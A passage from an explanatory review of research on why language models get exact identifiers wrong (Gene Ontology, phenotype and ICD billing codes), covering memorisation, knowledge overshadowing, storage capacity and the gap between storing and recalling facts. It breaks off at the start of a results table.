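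GPT-4 did best on all four. It got 37% of the ICD-10 codes right, 13% of the Gene Ontology codes, 1.3% of the Uberon codes and 0.7% of the Wikidata codes. Accuracy rose with how often a label and its code appeared together on the web. The Gene Ontology results give the clearest picture of the errors:

| Model | Right | Edits between wrong and right code | Label similarity of wrong answers | Invented codes among wrong answers | Different codes given |
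| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 12B | 0.7% | 4.4 | 0.15 | 6.9% | 1,353 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.4% | 4.3 | 0.19 | 11.8% | 5,558 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.1% | 4.0 | 0.30 | 6.4% | 7,182 |
| GPT-4 | 12.7% | 3.8 | 0.34 | 7.6% | 12,308 |

Only 7.6% of the Gene Ontology codes GPT-4 gave were invented. The test covered 42,854 codes, and there are ten million possible seven-digit numbers, so random numbers would almost never be real codes. Most of the codes seem to begin with 00, but even if they all did, at least 57% of random numbers beginning with 00 would not be real codes. GPT-4 must therefore have stored thousands of real codes as strings, though it often attached them to the wrong labels.

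A low share of invented codes doesn't always indicate broad knowledge. Pythia's share was even lower, but it gave only 1,353 different codes for 42,854 labels.

Label similarity measures whether a wrong code at least belongs to a similar concept. Bombieri and colleagues compared the words in the label they had asked about (A) with the words in the label that the model's code really belongs to (B), using the Jaccard similarity:

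J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two labels is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "Kidney development" and "kidney morphogenesis" share one word out of three, which gives 0.33, about the average for GPT-4's wrong answers. Some overlap is expected because many labels use the same words, such as "regulation of". Pythia's 0.15 is a rough estimate of how much.

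### Whether 3.8 edits is close

GPT-4's wrong Gene Ontology codes were 3.8 edits from the right ones on average. Most of the similarity comes from the format that all these seven-digit codes share.

Seven of the eight Gene Ontology codes that Bombieri and colleagues print as examples begin with 00. Suppose a model gets these two zeros right and picks the other five digits at random. Each of the five has a 9 in 10 chance of being wrong, so the number of wrong digits is on average

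5 × 0.9 = 4.5

The edit distance would be slightly lower, because inserting one digit and deleting another sometimes takes fewer edits than replacing every wrong digit. Pythia, which got fewer than 1% of the codes right, scored 4.4, almost exactly what this guess predicts.

GPT-4 therefore beat chance by about 0.6 of an edit, and even this small gain might not come from a partial memory of the digits. Related terms that curators added at the same time probably have neighbouring numbers, so the code for a related concept would share some digits with the right one. Shuffling GPT-4's wrong answers among the questions and measuring the distance again would be a good check, but Bombieri and colleagues report no such baseline. Label similarity is better evidence that GPT-4 had learned something relevant, since it more than doubled between Pythia and GPT-4 while the edit distance fell by only 13%.

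### Whether a stable answer is a remembered one

If a model has stored a code, small changes to the request should not change its answer. Bombieri and colleagues tested this idea on 1,000 Gene Ontology terms and 1,000 from ICD-10, with every model except GPT-4. They asked for each code in five languages, and at eleven settings of the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. For M attempts that produced U different answers, they scored stability as

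1 − (U − 1) / (M − 1)

The score is 1 if every answer is the same and 0 if they all differ. To compare stability with accuracy, the researchers sorted the terms into 50 groups by how often each label and its code appeared together on the web. For GPT-3.5 on the Gene Ontology, groups with more stable answers also had more correct answers, with a correlation of 0.95 across temperatures and 0.85 across languages. The pattern was weaker for the other two models.

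Repeating an identical prompt ten times at temperature zero didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones, because the models gave nearly the same answer each time in both cases. Better versions of the test still can't show whether a model remembers a particular string, because the correlations are between averages for whole groups of terms, and some invented package names came back ten times out of ten.

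### Medical billing codes

Hospitals in the United States use standard codes to bill for diagnoses and procedures. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, took more than 27,000 of these codes from a year of hospital records in each system. They gave four models the official description of each code and asked for the code itself. ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM are older and newer American versions of the disease classification, and CPT covers procedures. GPT-4 again did best:

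| Code system | Right | Invented codes among wrong answers | Right length among wrong answers | Three or more characters in a row right among wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICD-9-CM | 45.9% | 2.9% | 73.9% | 72.6% |
| ICD-10-CM | 33.9% | 18.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| CPT | 49.8% | 6.1% | 98.5% | 73.2% |

GPT-4's errors most often began after the third character. In the ICD systems, each additional character makes the diagnosis more specific. For example, every ICD-10-CM code that begins with E11 concerns type 2 diabetes, and the rest of the code specifies the complications. A model that gets only the first three characters right has usually identified the right disease but the wrong variety of it.

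Two doctors also rated how close the answers were in meaning to the right codes, using a sample of 200 codes from each coding system that favored common ones. GPT-4 got 46 of the ICD-10-CM codes in this sample wrong. The doctors judged 11% of those wrong codes to be equivalent to the right one and another 13% to be correct but too general.

The ICD-10 results from Bombieri and colleagues look very different. GPT-4's wrong codes were 5.4 edits from the right ones on average, and the labels of the wrong and right codes shared almost no words. The researchers had left out codes with more than four digits, so 5.4 edits would mean that almost no characters were right. The distance was also nearly the same for all four models, although Pythia got 0.6% of the codes right and GPT-4 got 37%. A mismatch in format between the answers and the reference list could produce these figures. The character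 counts from Soroush and colleagues are probably a better guide to what wrong ICD codes look like.

Soroush and colleagues ran their tests in December 2023, and newer models may well do better. But the task was artificially simple. According to Mount Sinai, the hospital group that provided the records, the researchers warned that models could do worse in real use, where the input is a doctor's notes instead of an official description.

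### Common strings in place of rare ones

Some models give the same few wrong codes repeatedly. Soroush and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 repeated its wrong ICD-10-CM codes about 94 times each on average, compared with 3.7 times for GPT-4. Bombieri and colleagues looked at the 500 Gene Ontology codes that each model repeated most. For Pythia, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5, these were mainly codes that often appear on the web with their labels. GPT-4's codes showed no such pattern.

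One possible explanation is *knowledge overshadowing*, in which a common fact displaces a rarer one that shares part of its wording. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning five models on facts, some of which appeared more often than others. The greater the imbalance, the more often the models gave the common answer where the rare one was right, even though they had been trained on both. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes a similar effect in models trained from scratch on artificial text, which let researchers control exactly how often each fact appeared.

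A model's training text might give the code for kidney development a hundred times and the code for kidney morphogenesis once. Requests for the two codes differ by a single word. Each example of the common pair makes the development code more probable after "kidney" and "GO:", and one example of the rare pair may not outweigh this when the request contains "morphogenesis" instead. Maninger and colleagues suspected something similar with web requests, where models tended to choose a familiar endpoint over the right one.

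Neither overshadowing experiment tested codes, and the evidence from codes fits the theory only partly. Larger models made more of these errors in the 2024 experiment, whereas GPT-4, the strongest model in the Gene Ontology test, had no bias towards common codes. This may be because every model in the experiment was trained on the same facts, while GPT-4 had probably already stored many more of the rare codes. The codes that models repeat most are also sometimes uncommon. In the medical study, the CPT code that nearly all the models repeated most was 84120, a urine test for porphyrins, which is not a routine procedure. Soroush and colleagues found no pattern in which codes the models repeated.

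Still, overshadowing would help explain why the format and topic are so often right when the exact string is wrong. Every Gene Ontology code in the training text is an example of the format, and every mention of a kidney term helps connect the word "kidney" with a small set of codes. But the model can learn which of those codes belongs to a particular label only from examples that contain that label, and a rare term may have hardly any. These errors are hard to catch automatically. Checking only the length would have passed 98.5% of GPT-4's wrong CPT codes, and even checking against the list of real codes would have passed 94%.

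## The view that the detail was never learned

The simplest explanation for a wrong code is that the model never learned the right one, because that code appeared too rarely in its training text. This explanation is strongest for arbitrary identifiers, which a model can't infer from anything else it has learned. A model that didn't learn such a code in training can produce it only by luck, however the question is worded and however long the model reasons.

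The idea that models miss rare facts comes from research on general knowledge in models that are now long out of date, and tests with codes are more recent. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) traces the idea's history. In 2022, Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models memorise more of the rare material in their training text. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rose by a similar amount each time model size increased by a given factor. The same year, Mallen and colleagues found that models were unreliable when answering from memory about less popular facts, but could answer when a search system supplied the text.

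### Common words with rare codes

In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) ran the largest test of this kind on phenotype codes. They asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, for the codes of 18,988 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology and 4,023 terms in the part of the Gene Ontology that names places in the cell. Only an exact match counted as right.

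The researchers estimated exposure in two ways. They searched PubMed Central for each term and, separately, for its code. They also counted how often curators had used the term in annotation, which means adding a disease's symptoms or a protein's location to a public database.

| | Phenotype terms | Cell component terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o right | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B right | 9.3% | 16.7% |
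| Terms never used in annotation | 40.4% | 54.4% |
| Right among terms never used | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Average search hits for the term | 30,903 | 3,962 |
| Average search hits for the code | 1.1 | 9.9 |

The models almost always failed on terms that curators had never used. Excluding those terms, GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 15% for phenotypes and 39% for cell components. The unused terms were probably in the training text, since both ontologies are public files that list every term with its code. Each term may well have appeared with its code a few times, which would mean that a few appearances were not enough for the models to learn the pair.

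The comparison between the two vocabularies shows that exposure to the codes matters more than exposure to the terms. Phenotype terms are nearly eight times as common in papers as cell component terms, but their codes are about one-ninth as common, and GPT-4o was only half as accurate on them. Doctors often write about seizures but rarely include the code, "HP:0001250", so a model can learn to write fluently about seizures from those papers without learning the code.

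Hier and colleagues then used nine features of each term and code to predict whether a model would get it right. The best predictors were mostly measures of how often people had used the code, while the length of the term and its place in the hierarchy mattered little. Bombieri and colleagues found a similar link with exposure.

The predictions were right for 95% of phenotype terms with GPT-4o, but predicting failure every time would have been right for 91%. They also identified only 48% of the terms that GPT-4o got right. Some of the shortfall must come from the measures, because PubMed Central is only a small part of these models' training data.

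Models did better on phenotype codes that begin with three zeros, which make up about a third of the total. The leading zeros were a strong predictor of success, though they have no obvious connection to exposure. Hier and colleagues suggest that the models split these codes into tokens more regularly. These codes may also be easier because they leave only four digits to remember, or because low numbers tend to belong to older entries, which have had more time to appear in print.

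### Training a model on the missing codes

Models see common codes more often than rare ones, but common codes also tend to stand for broader and more familiar concepts. A researcher can separate these effects by choosing which codes to train a model on and which to leave out.

Pericharla and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. For each task, they fine-tuned a copy on 600 pairs of terms and codes and held back another 600 pairs of similar rarity. Each training pair appeared in five wordings, up to 20 times per wording. Human genes were especially useful for the comparison because each has both a meaningful symbol, such as TP53, and an arbitrary number, such as HGNC:11998. The table shows how many answers changed after training.

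| Task | Newly right, trained pairs | Newly right, unseen pairs | Newly wrong, unseen pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gene name to symbol | 19.5% | 8.2% | 4.3% |
| Symbol to gene name | 50.5% | 24.7% | 3.7% |
| Gene Ontology term to code | 42.8% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Phenotype term to code | 20.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gene name to number | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Training on arbitrary codes taught the model some of those codes and almost nothing about others, as one would expect if the codes can't be inferred. With the Gene Ontology, the model lost slightly more unseen codes than it gained. With gene symbols, training on 600 genes corrected about half of the model's errors on 600 others, although it also introduced some new errors.

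In their preprint, Pericharla and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to meaning. In Llama's embeddings, a gene's name tends to be closer to its own symbol than to other symbols, while names and arbitrary codes show no such match. The researchers acknowledge that the effect is small, with an average similarity of 0.54 for matching pairs and 0.48 for mismatched ones, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

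Exposure could explain much of the contrast too. The gene symbols in the sample averaged about 9,300 hits in PubMed Central, whereas the numbers for the same genes averaged about one. The model may already have stored many of the unseen symbols and names, and training may have taught it to give them in the official form. That would fit the large gain in the reverse task, where the model had to write a gene's full name exactly. The experiment shows that gene symbols behave differently from arbitrary codes, but it can't separate the effect of meaning from that of familiarity.

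Earlier exposure also influenced which codes the model could learn from extra training, even though that training was the same for every pair. The model had failed on all of these phenotype codes beforehand. Those it then learned had an average of 2.5 hits in PubMed Central, compared with 0.6 for those it still got wrong. So a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model learned nothing about a code from earlier training, since it will often have learned the code too weakly to use.

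*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that were trained further on documents with updated facts. The models briefly learned facts about places and other entities that had been common in their original training text. They learned little about rare entities, and for some of these, no model ever learned the facts.

Counts in papers don't fully explain which identifiers the model learned, though. Gene numbers and phenotype codes both averaged about one hit, yet the model learned 1.2% of the gene numbers and 20.7% of the phenotype codes. A few heavily cited gene numbers probably account for most of their average, in which case the typical gene number is rarer than the average suggests.

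How much a model learns also depends on the set-up. In Pericharla and colleagues' earlier run, which used 200 training pairs per vocabulary, the model learned 77% of the Gene Ontology codes but only 2.5% of the phenotype codes. The Gene Ontology sample in that run came entirely from cell components, while the later run sampled all three parts of the ontology. The gain on unseen arbitrary codes was more stable, at between 0.2% and 1.2% in both runs.

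### Learning a whole code list by rote

A study of medical billing codes suggests that rote learning is much easier. In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained four models on all 74,260 ICD-10-CM codes and their official descriptions. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 3.4% to 97.5%, and the accuracy of three small Llama models rose from under 1% to almost 99%.

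The researchers tested the models on the same pairs used for training. The scores therefore measure how well the models memorised the list, not whether they could work out a code that was not on it. Accuracy often fell sharply when the input was not an official description. The researchers then trained two of the models further on examples of these variations. The table shows the results for the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B.

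| Input | After learning the list | After further training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official description | 98.8% | – |
| Description with medical abbreviations | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Description with typing errors | 58.4% | 94.2% |
| Description inside a longer sentence | 49.5% | 97.3% |
| Description with the words in another order | 36.2% | 87.5% |
| Several descriptions together | 3.9% | 98.0% |
| Real hospital notes | 0.0% | 69.2% |

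After the first stage, the model could supply nearly every code when given its official description, but it got none of the hospital notes right. Codes it hadn't learned can't explain scoring zero on the notes. Much of the problem was probably the unfamiliar form of the task. The row for several descriptions is a good comparison because the model only had to give two or more codes instead of one. It hardly ever managed this until it had seen examples, and then it was almost always right.

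Hospital notes remained harder even after the model was trained on 10,000 of them. It got the first listed code exactly right in 69.2% of 2,211 discharge summaries, most of them for heart and circulatory disease. It got the first three characters, which give the category, right in 87.2%, so more than half of its errors were in the right category.

Hou and colleagues examined 535 wrong codes from 200 notes to see what had gone wrong:

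- In 42%, nothing in the note supported the code, as with a code for tobacco dependence where the note did not mention smoking.
- In 38%, the note described symptoms but lacked the measurements needed for a definite diagnosis.
- In 12%, the model broke a coding rule, for example by giving separate codes for high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease where a single code covers both.
- In 8%, it misread the context, for example by coding a past cancer as a current one.

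The misreadings are clear reasoning failures. The broken rules may be too, although a model that never learned the rule would make the same mistake. If the proportions also hold for first-listed codes, these two groups account for about 6 of the 31 points between 69% and a perfect score. Adding the diagnoses made on too little evidence brings the total to about 18 points, which is a generous estimate of how much of the gap comes from reasoning failures.

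The other 13 points are difficult to assign. Some may be guesses. Others may come from notes that didn't contain enough information, since the researchers suggest adding laboratory results and scans. None of the four groups covers cases where the model identified the right diagnosis but failed to recall its code, so the analysis can't show how much of the gap is due to memory.

### Why rote training sometimes fails

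Models can also learn phenotype codes by rote. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on 17,066 phenotype terms and their codes. After 100 passes through the list, the model got 98.4% of the codes right. Earlier versions trained for roughly 20 passes did much worse.

| Study | Codes in training | Times the model saw each code | Parameters that training changed | Right after training |
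| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pericharla and colleagues, phenotypes | 600 | Up to 100 | A small added set | 21% |
| Wang and colleagues, phenotypes | 17,066 | 100 | A small added set | 98% |
| Hou and colleagues, billing codes | 74,260 | 10 | All, in the Llama models | 99% |

The number of repetitions per code can't be the whole explanation, because the model with the fewest repetitions did best. The total amount of training also differed. Pericharla and colleagues updated their model's parameters about 1,900 times, while Wang and colleagues updated theirs about 13,300 times, judging by the batch size they report. The low score for phenotype codes in the smaller experiment probably reflects limited training more than any special difficulty with the codes.

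Billing codes also have an advantage over phenotype codes because parts of them carry meaning. In Hou and colleagues' printed examples, codes for descriptions ending in "initial encounter" end in A, and codes for descriptions ending in "sequela" end in S. A model that trains on the whole list can learn such patterns once and apply them to thousands of codes, which may be one reason ten passes were enough. The researchers trained the model on every code, so they could not test how many it could construct without having seen them.

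The models' rote learning was also fragile. Wang and colleagues found that changing one letter of a term reduced accuracy from 98.4% to 10.2%. Accuracy was 11.2% on synonyms the model had not seen in training. Another version, trained on half of each term's synonyms, got 92.7% right on the other half. The first model had stored the codes but often could not produce them unless the request closely matched its training text.

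### How many codes fit in a model

Another way to test whether a model could have learned a set of codes is to measure how much information it can store, in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people with randomly chosen birthdays, universities and employers. Because the details were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits a model must have stored to predict them as well as it did.

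In one study, a model could hold about 2 bits per parameter if it saw each fact 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit if it saw each fact 100 times.

A rough calculation for the Human Phenotype Ontology shows how little space its codes need. Each code has seven digits, and a random digit contains log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits. The whole set therefore needs at most

18,988 × 7 × 3.32 ≈ 441,000 bits

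on top of the terms themselves, which a model has other reasons to know. At 1 bit per parameter, the codes would take up about 441,000 parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion, so they would fill about one millionth of the model, which nevertheless got fewer than one code in ten right.

Other estimates of capacity lead to the same conclusion. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.8 bits per parameter for a different model design trained on random labels. The figure depends on the model and on what counts as stored, but even the lowest leaves ample room for every phenotype code.

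Capacity still matters indirectly, because codes compete for it with everything else in the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much useless text. With 100 exposures per fact, the model stored about 20 times less of the useful information than without the added text. With 300 exposures the loss was threefold, and with 1,000 it was 1.3-fold. A rare fact is therefore less likely to be stored, both because it has few exposures and because other text displaces it more easily. Putting a marker at the start of every useful passage reduced the loss at 100 exposures from twentyfold to twofold, apparently because the model learned which text was worth storing.

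A typical phenotype code has about one hit in PubMed Central, far below the 100 exposures in these experiments. The real number of exposures is probably higher, because training text also includes databases, web pages and repeated copies.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, knew exactly how often each fact appeared in training because they invented 2,048 facts and added them to the training text. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 100 to 1,000 helped about as much as going from 10 to 100. They tested recall with multiple-choice questions, and writing an exact string from memory would presumably take more exposures. Exposure in one language helped very little with questions in another. For a small model trained on English and Arabic, it helped about 1% as much as exposure in the language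 of the question. Counting every mention of a fact, in any language, may therefore overstate how much useful exposure a model has had.

The number of exposures a fact needs isn't fixed, and probably depends on their timing as well. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers added fictional facts during training and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each exposure raised that probability slightly, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. This may be why ten passes were enough for the billing codes, where the training text contained nothing else, while ten mentions scattered across trillions of words could easily leave no usable memory.

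### Encyclopedia facts and obscure ones

The main objection to this view comes from WikiProfile, a benchmark that tests storage separately from recall. Its results show that today's best models have stored most of the facts tested, including many that they fail to give when asked. If the same were true of specification details, rarity would explain far fewer errors than the figures for codes suggest.

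Defenders of the view can reply that WikiProfile tests encyclopedia facts. Other websites copy, quote and translate encyclopedia articles, so the same fact may appear in many forms in a model's training data. Most phenotype codes get far less exposure, and the same is probably true of an optional field in a little-used web service.

Li provides some evidence that obscure facts are different. Li tested 93 open models on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, such as the founding year of a minor museum or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Newer models showed no measurable advantage over older ones of the same size, even though small models have become far better at reasoning. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one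 genuine work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations. Li concludes that better methods can compress a skill, but not an arbitrary fact, into fewer parameters.

The link with size comes partly from how Li chose the questions. Li removed any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which favours questions that larger models answer better. The test also measures recall, so larger models may be better at retrieving obscure facts as well as storing them.

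The largest models have also learned more of these facts over time. Li describes asking successive models about a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recalled that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from more than one year. The best current models would therefore probably score higher than GPT-4o's 8.8% on phenotype codes.

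The codes lend the objection some support. In the sample that Pericharla and colleagues used, GPT-4o gave the right code for 8.8% of phenotype terms. Given the codes and asked for the terms, it got none right. With the Gene Ontology, it got 33.3% right in one direction and 17.0% in the other. The researchers suggest that the directions differ because papers usually print the term before the code, so models see few examples of the reverse order. GPT-4o must have stored at least some of these pairs, since it could produce their codes, so its failure to name the terms in those pairs can't be because it never learned them.

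## The view that the detail is stored but cannot be retrieved

A model can store a string and still fail to produce it when asked. The model that Wang and colleagues trained by rote usually failed this way after a one-letter change to the term. If larger models fail for the same reason, making what they have already stored easier to retrieve may help more than adding documentation to their training text.

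The strongest case for this view is *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which introduced WikiProfile and tested 13 models on it. "Empty shelves" are facts that a model never stored, and "lost keys" are facts it stored but can't produce.

### Ten questions about one fact

To build WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, write questions about them, and use web searches to check that each question had only one answer. They then checked by hand the facts the strongest models had failed on. The finished dataset has 2,150 facts with ten questions each.

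One of the facts is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The ten questions about it follow.

| Task | Questions | What the model receives | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completion | 1 | The article's opening, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | 1 | The same text, then a question asking who the bassist was | Bobby Paterson |
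| Direct question | 2 | Only the question, in two wordings | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question | 2 | Only a question asking which band Paterson formed with the three others, in two wordings | Love and Money |
| Multiple choice | 4 | Each direct and reverse question with four options | As above |

Each model answers every question eight times. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the answers as correct, incorrect, partly correct or impossible to judge. The score for a question is

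g = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. The other two grades don't count, so three correct answers, one incorrect and four ungradable ones give a score of 0.75.

A fact counts as encoded if the model scores above 0.5 on at least one of the first two tasks, which resemble the text it probably saw in training. It counts as known only if the model scores above 0.5 on all four direct and reverse questions. The model always does the encoding tasks without thinking, because thinking might let it work out a fact it hadn't stored. It answers the other questions both with and without thinking.

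These tests sort facts into five profiles. The examples here are illustrations.

| Profile | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Encoding failure | The model can't supply Paterson's name even with the article's text in the prompt, and can't answer the four questions with or without thinking |
| Recall failure | It completes the article correctly, but without the article it names the wrong bassist or the wrong band, even with thinking |
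| Direct recall | It completes the article and answers all four questions straight away |
| Recall with thinking | It completes the article, but answers all four questions only after writing out what it recalls about Glasgow bands |
| Inference without encoding | It can't complete the article, but with thinking it works out both names from other facts about the musicians |

The last profile may also include stored facts that the two encoding tasks missed.

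### What the models stored and what they recalled

The table shows results for seven of the 13 models, as percentages of all facts. GPT-4.1 and the Gemma models were not specially trained to think, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
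| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 73.2% | 12.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 24 to 34% of all the facts despite having stored them. With thinking, this fell to 11 to 12%. Most of the remaining failures were recall failures, which outnumbered encoding failures by about seven to one for Gemini 3 Pro and three to one for GPT-5.

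Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. From the 1B to the 27B version of Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But the larger model had stored far more facts. Among stored facts, recall failures fell from 91% to 41%, so recall also improved considerably.

Rare facts were harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least viewed fifth of the articles and 99.5% of those from the most viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones. Thinking raised recall by about 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

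Reversing a question also made recall harder. GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded, but the reverse questions for only 74%. Thinking reduced this gap from nine percentage points to two. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference for any model.

When the questions were multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had stored the link in both directions but could not always produce the answer when the question reversed the order in the training text.

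For the models trained to think, thinking recovered 42 to 64% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but only 4 to 19% of the unencoded facts. Calderon and colleagues give slightly different ranges for the unencoded facts in different places, so the range here is calculated from their detailed results. Some of those percentages rest on very few facts, since Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40 unencoded facts. The difference is still large enough to support Calderon and colleagues' view that thinking mainly helps a model reach facts it has already stored.

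### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

WikiProfile's criteria make it easier for a fact to count as encoded than as known. A model needs to pass only one of two encoding tasks, but it must pass all four questions to know the fact. Suppose that it had a 90% chance of passing any task, whether the task tested encoding or recall, and that the results were independent. The expected shares would be

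encoded: 1 − 0.1² = 99%

known: 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

This would produce a 33-point gap even if recall were no harder than completing the article. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the real effect must be smaller.

The direct questions allow a fairer comparison because they have the same answer as the encoding tasks. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed them for 17% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 35% when it also had to pass the reverse questions. So about half of these failures involved only the reverse questions. The 17% is still substantial, although GPT-5 had to pass two questions instead of one to avoid a failure.

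Failures on reverse questions are weaker evidence of a recall problem, because the encoding tasks never require the reverse answer. The case for storage in that direction depends on multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes rule out options. In the Love and Money example, one of the wrong options is Friends Again, which appears in the question as the band that the new band's founders had left, so only three options are plausible.

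A model may also store a fact in a way that serves one task better than another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that recalling the same fact depends on different parameters in different tasks. A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may therefore have stored enough to recognise a name without having stored what it needs to write it.

The encoding tasks could also overstate storage, since about 100 words of context may help a model guess. The researchers tried to exclude facts that the context gave away, and Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so the context evidently didn't make the answers obvious. But a stronger model could make better use of the same clues, so its score may include some correct guesses.

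### Right answers that a model never writes

Another way to look for stored facts is to examine the numbers a model computes internally before it answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) did this with three open models of seven to nine billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors.

For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then scored every answer in several ways and measured knowledge as

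K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

Some scores used only the model's output, such as the probability it gave to an answer, or to the word "True" when it was asked whether that answer was correct. Another score came from a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input. The researchers trained the probe on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

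The question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" shows how the scores can differ. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and the full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability near zero. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked three of these pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

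On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than the best score from the model's output. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues call this gap *hidden knowledge*. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't written it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only questions where no version of the right answer appeared in the samples and its probability was below 1%.

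These cases matter because sampling more answers would hardly help. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21% to 24%. Accuracy would have been 32% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

A high rank from a probe doesn't prove that the model could produce the answer by itself. The researchers took the missing answers from a database, while all the wrong answers came from the model's samples, so the probe may have favoured some correct answers partly because they were tidier. The tests also covered only four types of fact, and none of the answers was a code or a field name.

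### Supplying only the first token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested recall by supplying the first token of the right answer and letting the model continue, without looking inside the model. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy. The correct first token also improved accuracy when responses had to match an accepted answer exactly.

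One objection is that the first token can help a model guess a fact it has not stored. For example, a model given "P" as the start of the host city of the 1900 Olympics can guess Paris. To test for this, Sok and colleagues compared the right first token with a wrong one that fit the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned about the same probability. Four models continued more confidently from the right token in 60 to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

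This suggests that the models had stored something about the right answer, but the preference is modest, and much of the improvement may still come from the clue. Letting the models reason without the clue gives better evidence. Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer at least once in 16 attempts for 77% of the errors that the first token had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors.

Many of these failures happen at the start of the answer. Giving Llama 3.1 8B the first token corrected more errors than all longer clues combined. The same could happen with specification details. A model might start a calendar's name field with "title" even if it would have completed "summary" correctly from its first few letters.

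### Training that improves or damages recall

If models have stored facts that they can't retrieve, training should be able to improve recall without teaching them those facts. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. The researchers removed any test question that asked about a fact used in training.

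The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google.

| Model | Before training | After training, with another model judging answers | After training, with an exact match required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
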